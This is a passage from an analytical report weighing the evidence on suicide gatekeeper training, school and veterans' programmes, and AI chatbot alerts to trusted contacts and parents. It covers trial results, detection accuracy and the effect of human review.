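| Confidence in the role | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Asking people about suicide | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Referring people to help | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Suicide attempts | Not measured | Not measured |

The Austrian figures are less reliable than the American ones because the evaluation had no control group and the researchers could match only 91 participants' answers before the course with their answers six months later. But Plöderl and colleagues also got 0.13 when they averaged seven earlier results on asking about suicide, so the small effect is not unique to Austria.

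### Wyman's trial in 32 schools

The American trial also shows who acted on the training. Wyman, Brown and colleagues began the trial in Cobb County, Georgia, in 2004 and published the main results in 2008. They describe it in *How Do School Staff Benefit from Gatekeeper Training in Suicide Prevention?* (2023). They randomly assigned 32 middle and high schools, with about 55,000 students, to receive QPR immediately or after a wait, and followed a random sample of 342 staff, most of them teachers.

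After a year, staff in the schools that trained first were no more likely on average to ask students about suicide. Even among staff who had taken the course, the increase was small (d = 0.23). More than three-quarters of staff asked no students about suicide in any of the periods the surveys covered. The benefit was mostly among staff who already asked students about suicide or distress before the course, and 87% of staff showed no benefit on this measure.

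Wyman's team had set out two theories of how training might work. The "gatekeeper surveillance" theory is that suicidal students show warning signs, so any adult who learns the signs will spot more of them, and every trained adult should help about equally. The "gatekeeper engagement" theory is that many students hide their distress, so an adult has to be talking with them already to find out. The results fit the second theory better. Staff who asked students about distress, and staff whose students came to them with problems, were more likely to refer students a year later, while gains in knowledge and confidence did not predict referrals.

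One reason, according to a survey of the students, is that those in most danger were the least inclined to approach the adults whom the district was training. Of the students who had attempted suicide, 18% said they would talk to a school counsellor if life overwhelmed them, compared with 38% of other students. Only 22% believed that a counsellor could help, compared with 47% of the others.

If engagement matters this much, an alert should work best when it goes to someone the user already confides in, which favours chosen contacts over supervising parents. But people who receive an alert may do more than the trial's results suggest. An alert identifies a particular person to ask, which a teacher who has seen no sign of danger doesn't have. A parent told that their daughter may be suicidal also has a much stronger reason to act than someone who has only attended a course.

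Rehearsing the conversation during training may help people act. In one trial in the review by Mo and colleagues, 147 school staff and parents took QPR with or without rehearsal. Those who rehearsed performed better immediately afterwards (d = 0.46). Three months later the difference was no longer clear, and the two groups had made about the same number of referrals.

A larger trial, described in *The Garrett Lee Smith Memorial Act* (Goldston and Walrath, 2023), had a more encouraging result. Researchers randomly varied whether 661 trainees did role play during their course and whether they got a refresher later. Neither made a significant difference alone, but among trainees who did role play, those who also got the refresher were more likely to identify young people at risk, refer them and go with them to get help. The refresher was a cheap, text-based role-play exercise that trainees received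 by email after six months. OpenAI could offer something similar to people who accept an invitation to be a trusted contact.

### Fewer questions and fewer referrals

In Virginia, Reis and Cornell surveyed 238 counsellors and teachers who had taken QPR training, on average about five months earlier, and 172 who had not. According to Mo and colleagues, the trained staff knew slightly more about suicide, but they had questioned fewer potentially suicidal students (d = 0.36) and referred fewer to mental health services (d = 0.37). They had made more contracts with students (d = 0.44), presumably agreements in which a student promises not to act on suicidal thoughts.

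This could mean that the course taught staff to tell serious danger from ordinary unhappiness, so that they questioned the right students and handled more cases themselves. Cornell's *Evaluation of Student Suicide Prevention Training in Virginia* gives some support to that reading. This wider survey of 1,021 staff also covered a longer course. Trained staff were more likely than untrained staff to work with suicidal students themselves and less likely to refer them elsewhere. They also reported fewer attempts by students.

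But the training may not have caused these differences. Staff were not randomly assigned to take the course, and Reis and Cornell had no measurements from before it. If schools with fewer suicidal students trained more staff, those staff would report fewer questions, referrals and attempts even if the course had no effect. Staff also don't learn of every attempt. The study is therefore equally weak evidence that QPR discourages referrals and that it prevents attempts.

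There are other signs that referrals can fall at first. Goldston and Walrath mention programmes in which fewer students were referred after training began, until a large enough share of the staff had taken it. A company that counted check-ins or referrals after introducing alerts could easily misread a fall or a rise if it didn't know what happened to the users.

### The SEYLE trial

The best direct test of whether QPR prevents attempts is Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe (SEYLE), which Danuta Wasserman and colleagues published in 2015. They recruited 11,110 pupils, with a median age of 15, from 168 schools in ten European countries, and randomly assigned whole schools to one of four arms. Assigning individual pupils would have mixed the groups, because pupils in every arm could have had contact with the trained teachers at their school.

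| Arm | What happened in the schools | Odds ratio for a suicide attempt within 12 months, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| QPR | Teachers and other staff took the course | About 0.70, not statistically significant |
| Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM) | Pupils attended interactive lectures, role play and workshops | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) |
| Professional screening (ProfScreen) | Clinicians reviewed every pupil's questionnaire and invited those with high scores for an assessment | About 0.65, not statistically significant |
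| Control | Classrooms displayed YAM's educational posters | 1 (the comparison) |

*Suicide prevention program on suicidal behaviors and mental wellbeing* describes the QPR course in SEYLE as a two-hour lecture and an hour of role play. YAM taught the pupils themselves about depression, anxiety, coping and risk, and gave them a 32-page booklet to take home, according to *Investigating the effectiveness of three school based interventions for preventing psychotic experiences*.

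None of the programmes had a detectable effect after three months. After twelve months, 14 pupils in the YAM schools (0.70%) reported a suicide attempt, compared with 34 in the control schools (1.51%). YAM also significantly reduced severe suicidal ideation. QPR had no significant effect on either outcome. No participant died by suicide.

QPR may still have had an effect. The National Elf Service, a British website that appraises mental health research, points out that the trial was large enough to detect only a halving of attempts. An odds ratio of 0.70 among the roughly 2,000 QPR pupils in the analysis implies about 21 attempts. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.2, so training staff may have cut attempts by more than half or raised them somewhat. To detect a 30% reduction reliably, the trial would have needed about 10,000 pupils in each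 arm, five times as many as it had.

Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *QPR Gatekeeper Training*, a review for state policymakers, examined the QPR arm separately and found no significant effect on either of two outcomes (p = 0.225 and p = 0.852). It also notes that the analysis excluded pupils who had ever attempted suicide or had recently had severe suicidal thoughts. SEYLE therefore tested whether the programmes prevent first attempts among pupils who mostly seemed safe. It provides little evidence about people who already seem to be in danger, who are the people an alert concerns.

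The evidence for YAM is better, but not conclusive. On a simple calculation, three or four more attempts in the YAM schools would have made the result statistically non-significant. The National Elf Service also objects that the researchers compared three programmes with the control group at two points in time without correcting for multiple comparisons. YAM's confidence interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.013. That would still be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, but not after a correction for all six, which lowers it to 0.008. Wasserman and her colleague Vladimir Carli replied that their statistical model had taken all four groups into account together, and that they had limited the number of tests by not comparing the programmes with one another.

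The trial didn't compare teaching pupils with training staff, so it doesn't show that teaching pupils works better. The difference between about 21 attempts and 14 could easily be due to chance. Only 41% of the pupils approached took part, which makes it harder to say how the programmes would do in an ordinary school. Carli and Wasserman blamed the consent procedures that a trial requires, and expected more pupils to join outside a trial.

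Broader reviews favour programmes for pupils. *A Guide for Schools on Student Directed Suicide Prevention Programs Eligible* (2023) cites a 2021 review by Mann and colleagues, which found that teaching pupils reduced attempts, while training only the adults in a school had weaker and inconsistent benefits. In a 2022 review by Walsh and colleagues, pupils who took part in school programmes had 28% to 34% lower odds of a suicide attempt. The programmes with the better record change what the young person knows and does, whereas an alert, like QPR for teachers, works through an adult.

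### County comparisons in the United States

The most favourable evidence on training comes from a much larger programme, funded under the Garrett Lee Smith Memorial Act. Congress passed the act in 2004 to pay for youth suicide prevention in states, tribal communities and colleges. Between 2005 and 2019, 97% of the grantees ran gatekeeper training.

*Effect of the Garrett Lee Smith Memorial Suicide Prevention Program* (2015) compared 466 counties that had the programme between 2006 and 2009 with 1,161 similar counties that did not. It measured attempts using the responses of about 141,000 people in those counties to a national survey. In the year after the activities, the programme counties had 4.9 fewer attempts per 1,000 people aged 16 to 23 (confidence interval 1.8 to 8.0).

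*Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith youth suicide prevention program* (2015) used death records and found 1.33 fewer suicides per 100,000 people aged 10 to 24 in the year after training (p = 0.02). The absolute difference is small, but suicide is rare at those ages. Goldston and Walrath, who both worked on evaluations of the programme, report an estimate of 427 lives saved by 2010.

Counties that win grants differ from those that don't, so a plain comparison would be unfair. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched counties using propensity scores. They estimated how likely each county was to have the programme, given its poverty, income, ethnic make-up, age structure, population, rurality and past suicide rates, and then compared counties with similar estimates. For example, if two poor rural counties each had a 30% chance of having the programme and only one did, the other is a reasonable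 guide to what would have happened in the first without it.

Matching can balance only what the researchers measured. States and tribes had to compete for the money, and those that won may have had more motivated officials or better-organised services, which data on income and age would not capture. The researchers therefore also checked outcomes that a youth programme should not affect. If the winning counties had been improving in general, suicides among older adults and deaths of young people from other causes should have fallen there too, but neither did. This makes the result considerably more believable, though it can't rule out something that affected only young people's suicide risk, such as a state's decision to hire more school counsellors.

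The first two studies found a benefit in the year after the activities and none later. *Long-term impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program* (Godoy Garraza, Kuiper and colleagues, 2019) followed counties through 2015 and found a longer-lasting benefit. Youth suicide rates were 0.9 per 100,000 lower after one year and 1.1 lower after two. Counties that kept the programme going for several years had larger and longer-lasting reductions, and rural counties had the largest. Three or more years after the activities stopped, the difference was no longer significant.

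The benefit grew with more years of activity and faded when the activity ended, as one would expect if the programme worked. This pattern also suggests that a single round of training is not enough. People forget what they learned, and staff leave. With alerts, a contact could likewise forget the advice they read when accepting the role if they aren't needed until three years later.

The evaluators used gatekeeper training in a county as a marker for the whole programme. The grants also paid for screening (which about 70% of state and tribal grantees carried out), crisis hotlines, public education, support for people bereaved by suicide, and better follow-up after hospital. Any of these could have produced the fall in suicides and attempts, and Goldston and Walrath say the evaluations can't show which activities are responsible.

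The programme's figures suggest that identifying and referring young people was not the main cause. The attempts study implies that about 79,000 attempts were prevented by 2010. According to Goldston and Walrath, grantees identified only about 83,000 young people at risk through training and screening from 2005 to 2019. Most of them would not have made an attempt, so finding and helping them could account for only a fraction of the 79,000. Either the grantees recorded far fewer people than they found, or most of the benefit came from something else, or the estimate is too high. The claim that the programme saves $4.50 in health care for every dollar spent depends on the same estimate.

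One grantee, the White Mountain Apache tribe, combined detection with organised follow-up. It had set up its own system in 2001 to record suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths, and from 2006 it used grant money to expand this work, matching the support it offered to each person's level of risk. Suicide deaths per 100,000 people were 38% lower during the six years of the programme than in the five years before. As with an alert to a relative, a report of danger led to an offer of help, but here a community programme made the offer, so no relative had to improvise one. There was no comparison group, so the fall could also reflect an unusually bad period beforehand.

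### Recent studies in China, the Netherlands and Australia

Newer studies have tested longer courses and online training for the public. None of the three studies below measured whether suicidal behaviour changed.

The Chinese trial is the strongest evidence so far that training can change what people do. In *Enhancing Teacher Gatekeeper Skills for Suicide*, Chen, Qu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 84 schools in Yunfu, a relatively poor city in Guangdong, to an eight-session course or a waiting list. Mental health teachers learned the course online and then taught it in person to more than 2,000 class teachers, who practised by taking turns as the gatekeeper, the student and an observer.

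Over the following year, teachers in the trained schools said they had identified 2,096 students at risk, compared with 1,335 in the others. They also followed up more often:

| | Trained schools | Waiting-list schools |
|---|---|---|
| Students identified as at risk | 2,096 | 1,335 |
| Of these, teacher talked to the student | 37% | 22% |
| Teacher talked to the student's parents or carers | 37% | 22% |
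| Teacher referred the student to professional help | 20% | 12% |

If the percentages apply to the students identified, trained teachers referred about 420 students and untrained teachers about 160. These differences are large and contrast with Wyman's results. Eight sessions with repeated practice may be more effective than 90 minutes of training. Chinese class teachers are also responsible for their pupils' welfare and see them every day, so they fit Wyman's description of an engaged adult.

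However, all the figures come from the teachers, who knew whether they had taken the course and may have wanted to show that they had used it. They may also have come to see more students as at risk. Chen and colleagues collected no data on students' suicidal behaviour. Such data would have been especially useful for the question of alerts, because trained teachers told several hundred more families that a child might be suicidal, and the trial could have shown what happened afterwards.

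The Dutch study looked more directly at friends and relatives. In *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training*, von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues (2026) followed people who took a free one-hour course about young people at risk. Of the 9,182 participants, 1,142 were informal gatekeepers: 659 relatives, 288 friends and 195 people with a personal interest. The relatives began with the least knowledge and confidence of any group. About 40% of the informal gatekeepers dropped out, but those who finished the course improved about as much as the professionals.

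Three months later, 40% of those who replied had talked with a young person about suicidal thoughts, and informal gatekeepers were more likely to have done so than professionals. Without a control group, the study can't show that the course prompted these conversations, and a mother who takes such a course probably already has a particular child in mind. Nearly 88% of those who finished the course did not reply, so the replies included fewer than 100 informal gatekeepers. Those who had used the course may have been the most likely to reply.

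As in Wyman's trial, people who felt more knowledgeable or confident after the course were not significantly more likely to act. People who had taken further training were significantly more likely to act, perhaps because they were more committed to begin with. Some participants described young people who didn't want their parents to know. When one student refused to have her parents told, the gatekeeper let her choose between telling them and telling a family doctor, and she chose the doctor. The current alerts to parents don't allow this kind of negotiation.

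*The Web-Based Recognise and Respond Gatekeeper Training Program* (Chakouch, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compared two online courses in a randomised trial of 524 Australian adults. One group took QPR and the other took a new course with Australian examples and services. This was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the new course was at least nearly as good as the established one. The researchers decided beforehand that the new course could score up to 5 points worse on a confidence scale from 6 to 30 and still count as equivalent.

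The new course passed, with average confidence after training at 24.6 in that group and 25.1 in the QPR group. The allowance was larger than the roughly 4.3 points by which QPR itself had raised confidence, so in a big enough trial a course that did nothing for confidence could also have passed. This matters little here because the actual scores were close, and the trial shows that the two courses are about equally good at making people feel prepared. A more serious limitation is that everyone took a course and the researchers measured only confidence, attitudes and knowledge, so the trial can't show whether either course prevents suicide attempts.

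About 43% of the participants had past or current suicidal thoughts, and 25% had lost someone to suicide. People who volunteer for such a course are not typical, but those who agree to be a trusted contact may resemble them, and an alarming alert could distress some of these contacts.

### Changing the peer group before a crisis

Other programmes try to prevent crises by strengthening the ties between people who study or work together. Gatekeepers step in once someone shows signs of danger, while these peer-group programmes try to change everyone's habits and friendships beforehand, so that fewer people become isolated and asking for help seems normal.

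In Sources of Strength, a programme for high schools, adults train students from different social circles as peer leaders. The leaders encourage their friends to draw on the support in their lives and to involve a trusted adult when someone is struggling. Because the leaders come from many groups, the message should also reach students who would never approach a counsellor.

*Addressing Suicide and Mental Health Through Universal Childhood Intervention* reports that a first trial by Wyman and colleagues had some promising results, but that a comparison of the schools, which the researchers had randomised in pairs, found no significant effects. Their later trial randomised 22 schools and found a significant reduction in self-reported suicide attempts over 18 months. It and SEYLE are among the few randomised trials in which a programme for ordinary pupils reduced attempts.

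Twenty-two schools is a small number, however many pupils they have. Pupils at the same school share teachers, friends and local events, so their answers are partly alike and each extra pupil adds less information than a pupil from a new school would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

1 + (pupils per school − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that lies between schools. If it is 0.005 and each of 22 schools has 500 pupils, the design effect is about 3.5, so the 11,000 pupils provide only as much information as about 3,100 independent ones. With the same correlation, the 11,110 pupils of SEYLE, spread over 168 schools, would provide as much information as more than 8,000 independent pupils. Pupils in the later Sources of Strength trial reported their own attempts, so the programme may have changed how they reported attempts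 as well as how they behaved.

Wingman-Connect applies a similar idea in the US Air Force. New personnel train with their classmates in sessions meant to build cohesion, shared purpose and ways of dealing with stress.

Sources of Strength and Wingman-Connect try to build relationships among people who see each other every day, most of whom will never be suicidal, whereas an alert uses a relationship the user already has, at a moment of danger. The programmes might help someone who has nobody to name as a trusted contact, provided they reach that person. Mo and colleagues caution that suicidal students often withdraw from their classmates, which can also keep peer leaders from reaching them.

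## How many people in danger an alert would reach

The main attraction of AI-triggered alerts is that some people who have withdrawn from everyone around them still confide in a chatbot. But an alert can help them only if the software recognises the danger, there is somebody to notify, and the alert arrives in time.

### Recognising talk of suicide and predicting an attempt

People often confuse two tasks when they make claims about detection. Recognition is judging whether a conversation contains signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, while prediction is judging whether the person will go on to attempt suicide.

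Researchers score a system against a reference standard, which they treat as the truth. For recognition, the standard is usually a clinician's reading of the same conversation. For prediction, it has to be what the person later did, according to medical records or interviews.

Researchers summarise a system's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people in the target group whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of everyone else whom it doesn't flag. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing who the target group is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,500 users express suicidal intent in a given week and 30 of them will attempt suicide within a month. Software that flagged all 1,500 and nobody else would have perfect sensitivity and specificity for recognising expressed intent, but 98% of the people it flagged would not attempt suicide within the month.

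Anyone who expresses suicidal intent could probably use support, so those flags would not be mistakes. But they would not identify people about to make an attempt, and they would miss anyone who made one without telling the chatbot. OpenAI's sample notice tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, not that an attempt is imminent.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

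OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of how often users disclose suicidal thoughts. It estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The first estimate leaves out people who only hint at such thoughts, so it may understate how many users are at risk.

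OpenAI described these figures as initial estimates and warned that they could change substantially as its methods improved. In August 2026, NPR applied the same 0.15% estimate, by then ten months old, to a user base that had grown to 900 million and got 1.35 million people a week.

A footnote in the same post says that OpenAI has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful fraction of the conversations that matter. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of OpenAI's own detection.

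In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of replies from ChatGPT's new model met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. These percentages rate ChatGPT's replies. Because the test included only conversations of this kind, it can't show how often software raises a false alarm in an ordinary one.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a change that could improve recognition. A separate model now writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time, so that ChatGPT can connect a hint in one chat with a request in another. OpenAI reports that safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50%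 improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI says the notes guide ChatGPT's replies but doesn't say whether they also affect alerts.

OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that when ChatGPT fails to block harmful content, the usual reason is that its classifier (software that sorts content into categories) rated the content as less serious than it was. If the alerts depend on a similar classifier, some people in serious danger will not trigger an alert.

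Clinicians' judgement is an imperfect standard for testing a detector, too. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate the chatbot's replies, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If they disagreed as often about a user's level of risk, which they were not rating, even an excellent detector would appear to make many errors when scored against any one clinician.

### Outside tests of alerts to parents

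The most direct test of whether alerts go out comes from *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. Testers posed as teenagers in the weeks before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode on 18 August. They created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived.

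Two accounts that the testers had used for weeks did produce alerts:

| Account, registered to a 13-year-old | Prompts sent | Prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the teen mode | 990 | 541 | 2, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| After the teen mode | 450 | 251 | 2, each within an hour of testing on the topic |

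Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without triggering an alert to a parent.

OpenAI disputes the tests. It told Common Sense Media that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it has since added this to a help page. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, OpenAI said most of the tests may have ended before the controls were active. Common Sense Media found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it stands by its interpretation.

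The paper doesn't report how many accounts had been linked for long enough. If only six had, a system that sends alerts in up to 39% of such cases could still have sent none. That rate would be poor for explicit disclosures, but very different from never sending an alert. Two accounts with alerts are also too few to show that history made the difference, and they differed from the new accounts in other ways, including the number of prompts.

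Two alerts for 541 prompts do not imply a sensitivity of 0.4%, because one alert can cover a whole series of disclosures and a parent would not want hundreds of alerts. A better test would use many accounts, each making one scripted disclosure after its link had been active for a day, and would include harmless conversations to measure false alarms.

Common Sense Media also checked whether ChatGPT's replies pointed users to help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 different mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. After the teen mode launched, ChatGPT failed to offer one in more than a quarter of the cases where it was warranted. This test measured replies rather than alerts, but both depend on recognising that a teenager is in trouble.

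### From a million users to 24 alerts

The companies have not published the accuracy of their systems, so this example uses assumed numbers, not estimates of any real product's performance. Suppose that a chatbot has a million adult users in a given week and that 1,500 of them (0.15%, matching OpenAI's figure) are at risk, meaning a careful clinician who read their chats would have serious concerns. Suppose also that the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, and that 2% of users have a contact who has accepted.

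The software would flag 1,200 of the 1,500 people at risk and miss 300. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 998,500 users, or about 1,000 people. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that concern someone who really is at risk, would be:

1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 1,000) ≈ 55%

Nearly half the flags would be wrong even though the software is right about 999 of every 1,000 people who are not at risk. There are so many of those people that a tiny error rate produces almost as many false flags as true ones. Small changes in specificity therefore have a large effect:

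| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1,200 | 100 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 1,000 | 55% |
| 99.5% | 1,200 | 5,000 | 19% |
| 99% | 1,200 | 10,000 | 11% |

A flag can lead to an alert only if the user has a contact. If 2% of users are enrolled, about 24 of the true flags and 20 of the false ones would be for users with a contact. If the company sent an alert for each of these flags, it would notify the contacts of about 24 of the 1,500 people at risk, or 1.6%.

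Even software with perfect sensitivity would raise that number only from 24 to 30, while doubling enrolment to 4% would raise it to 48.

False alarms also add up over time. If the software wrongly flagged a random 0.1% of ordinary users each week, about 5% of them would be flagged at least once in a year. Real errors are probably not random, because someone who writes dark fiction or works on a crisis line may be flagged repeatedly. Fewer users would then be wrongly flagged, but their contacts might each get several false alarms.

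The same problem could affect OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. If that were the share of users flagged by software with the accuracy assumed above, about 0.10% of users would have been flagged wrongly, and the true share at risk would be roughly 0.06%. OpenAI may well have corrected for such errors, but it doesn't explain in its post how it arrived at the estimate.

### What human review could change

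A reviewer can often recognise a novelist's research, a quoted lyric or a student's essay that the software mistook for a disclosure. OpenAI's reviewers check every Trusted Contact notice before it goes out. The effect depends on how strict they are, as two invented sets of reviewers show:

| | Alerts about people at risk | Alerts about others | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 24 | 20 | 55% |
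| Permissive reviewers, who pass 98% of true flags and dismiss 40% of false ones | 24 | 12 | 66% |
| Strict reviewers, who pass 90% of true flags and dismiss 80% of false ones | 22 | 4 | 84% |

Strict review would spare 16 families a false alarm, but it would also block alerts for about two people in danger. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much an alert helps and how much a false one hurts, and no one has measured either. Review cannot identify people in danger whom the software failed to flag, because reviewers never see their conversations.

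Review also takes staff. At the rates in the example, a service with 900 million weekly users would have about 40,000 flags a week from users with a contact. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,600 hours a week, or 165 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so it probably has far fewer enrolled users or flags a much smaller share of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. That group may not be the one that reviews alerts, but a backlog among alert reviewers would delay notices.

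### People without a contact

The 2% in the example is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many users have enrolled or how many alerts it has sent. It gave NPR no data on either. 凤凰网's summary of OpenAI's first report on teenage users, from October 2026, doesn't include the number of alerts sent to parents.

Enrolment may be low because adults have to find Trusted Contact in the settings, and the users NPR checked with in September had not been told it existed. When the reporter's colleague asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot replied that it saw no such feature and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after the reporter corrected it. The colleague was using voice mode, where the feature doesn't work, which may explain the first answer. That answer would still discourage anyone who asked in the same way.

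The feature is easier to set up than to find. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried it for NPR and found the steps simple, though she thought someone very upset might find them harder to follow. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to a user who types about suicidal thoughts and seems to be in significant distress. That suggestion would reach the right people but perhaps too late, since the chosen contact has up to a week to accept. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins would prefer that OpenAI offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

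Even a well-publicised feature would leave people out:

- **People with nobody to name.** OpenAI advises users to choose an adult they know well and have an ongoing relationship with. Someone who is estranged from family and has lost touch with friends may have no such person.
- **People on the wrong account or service.** Trusted Contact covers personal accounts but not shared workspaces for businesses and universities, and it is not available in every country, according to OpenAI. It can't detect what somebody tells a different company's chatbot.
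- **People who confide nothing.** A user who asks ChatGPT only for recipes gives the software nothing to flag, however much danger they are in.
- **Teenagers without linked accounts.** Their parents get no alerts at all. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

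The number and accuracy of alerts also depend on who enrols. The example assumes that people at risk are as likely to have a contact as anyone else. If they were half as likely, as Jennifer Lockman's concern about people who have never told anyone might suggest, true alerts would fall from 24 to 12 while false alerts stayed at about 20, so 38% of alerts would concern someone at risk. If the prompt to distressed users made them twice as likely to enrol, there would be 48 true alerts, and 71% of all alerts would be correct. A company could therefore make its alerts more accurate without changing the software, by persuading more people at risk to sign up.

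### Whether the alert arrives in time

Suicidal crises develop at different speeds. Some people have suicidal thoughts for months before a crisis, and some never reach one. But many people who survive an attempt recall that less than an hour passed between deciding to act and acting. The most intense danger often passes, so having company during that time could matter a lot.

Even if OpenAI always met its one-hour target for review, an alert could easily come too late for someone who had already decided to attempt suicide when they triggered it. In Common Sense Media's tests, the two slow alerts took three hours and three days. The organisation found that some mental health apps for teenagers were much faster. A parent or guardian received a call within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure, and a call is harder to miss than an email.

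Even a prompt alert can be hard to act on. The alerts that Common Sense Media received did not give the time of the conversation that triggered them, so a parent reading one could not tell whether the danger arose ten minutes earlier or the previous afternoon. Neither alert on the later account was repeated, although the testers kept raising the same topics.

An alert is more likely to help when the user discloses suicidal thoughts well before the most dangerous hours. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT of her plans about three months before she died. In such a case, whether the software flags an early disclosure matters much more than an hour's delay. A lower threshold for flagging would give friends and relatives more time, but would also flag many more people who were never going to make an attempt. In the example, a fall in specificity from 99.9% to 99.5% would raise the number of false alerts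 before review from 20 to about 100 a week.

When a crisis develops within minutes, ChatGPT can help fastest by showing the user a link to a crisis line or suggesting that they call their trusted contact, because neither has to wait for a reviewer.

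## What earlier software-triggered outreach achieved

A British charity, a social network, an American health service, thousands of American schools and the makers of monitoring apps for parents all used software to tell one person that another may be suicidal before AI companies did. Only the health service appears to have published a controlled evaluation that measured suicide attempts.

| System | Who gets the alert | Who agreed to it | Suicidal behaviour measured |
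|---|---|---|---|
| REACH VET, from 2017 | Clinicians who treat the patient | Patients do not sign up | Recorded attempts and deaths |
| Samaritans Radar, 2014 | A Twitter user who follows the person | The follower only | None |
| Facebook's detection system, from 2017 | Facebook's reviewers, then sometimes emergency services | Users do not sign up | None published |
| School monitoring software | School staff, and sometimes parents or police | The school district; families may be unable to opt out | Suicide rates in one comparison of counties |
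| MMGuardian, an app for parents | The parent who subscribes | The parent | None |

### REACH VET

The VA, the US veterans' department behind the caring letters, launched REACH VET in April 2017, according to Government Executive (2025). Each month, a statistical model estimates patients' suicide risk from their medical records, including diagnoses, medication, past attempts and use of health care, and flags the 0.1% with the highest scores. That was about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*.

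A coordinator at each VA facility sees the names on a dashboard and passes them to the patients' clinicians. The clinician reviews the patient's treatment, contacts them and offers more help, such as a safety plan or closer follow-up. Friends and relatives are not alerted.

Patients who enter a programme at a bad time, as flagged patients do, tend to improve with or without it. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, accounted for this by comparing 40,816 patients flagged in 2017 and 2018 with patients who scored just below the threshold. They also ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to identify the patients it would have flagged then and those who would have scored just below the threshold.

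The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt, from the six months before each patient entered the group to the six months after.

| | Top 0.1% | Just below the threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme (2017–18) | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Before the programme (2014–15) | −7 | −3 | −4 |

In 2014 and 2015, the share fell by 7 points in the top group even though no clinician had received an alert. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole 10-point fall in the later period to REACH VET. The triple-differences estimate of the effect is 2 points, the gap between the two differences in the last column.

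McCarthy and colleagues emphasise an effect of 5 points (confidence interval 3 to 6), which is adjusted for age and sex. The increase from 2 points before adjustment is surprising, because the four groups had average ages between 49 and 53 and were all 92% to 94% men. The statistical model used for the adjustment may explain more of the increase than age or sex does, so the smaller estimate seems safer.

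Both estimates assume that outcomes in the groups would have changed similarly without the programme. Earlier trends in attempts differed slightly between the groups, but the difference was close to zero. As with the caring letters, closer contact with clinicians may also have revealed more attempts, which would hide some of the benefit.

The programme also appears to have changed patients' care. Over six months, flagged patients completed an average of 0.31 more outpatient appointments each and had slightly fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among patients with no safety plan from the previous two years, the share who got one rose by about 4 percentage points, or 8 after adjustment. By December 2018, staff were trying to contact 86% of flagged patients and reaching 71% of those, or about 61% overall.

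Deaths did not clearly change. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients (0.28%) died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 similar patients (0.25%) before the programme. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the analysis to patients flagged up to June 2021:

| Time since flagging | Hazard ratio for suicide | Confidence interval |
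|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

Over two years, the programme may have cut suicides by about a third or raised them by about a quarter. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year. They also suggest that the programme may do less for the people most likely to die, who are older and more often men than those who survive an attempt. The pattern was reversed in the WHO trial, where deaths fell but attempts did not.

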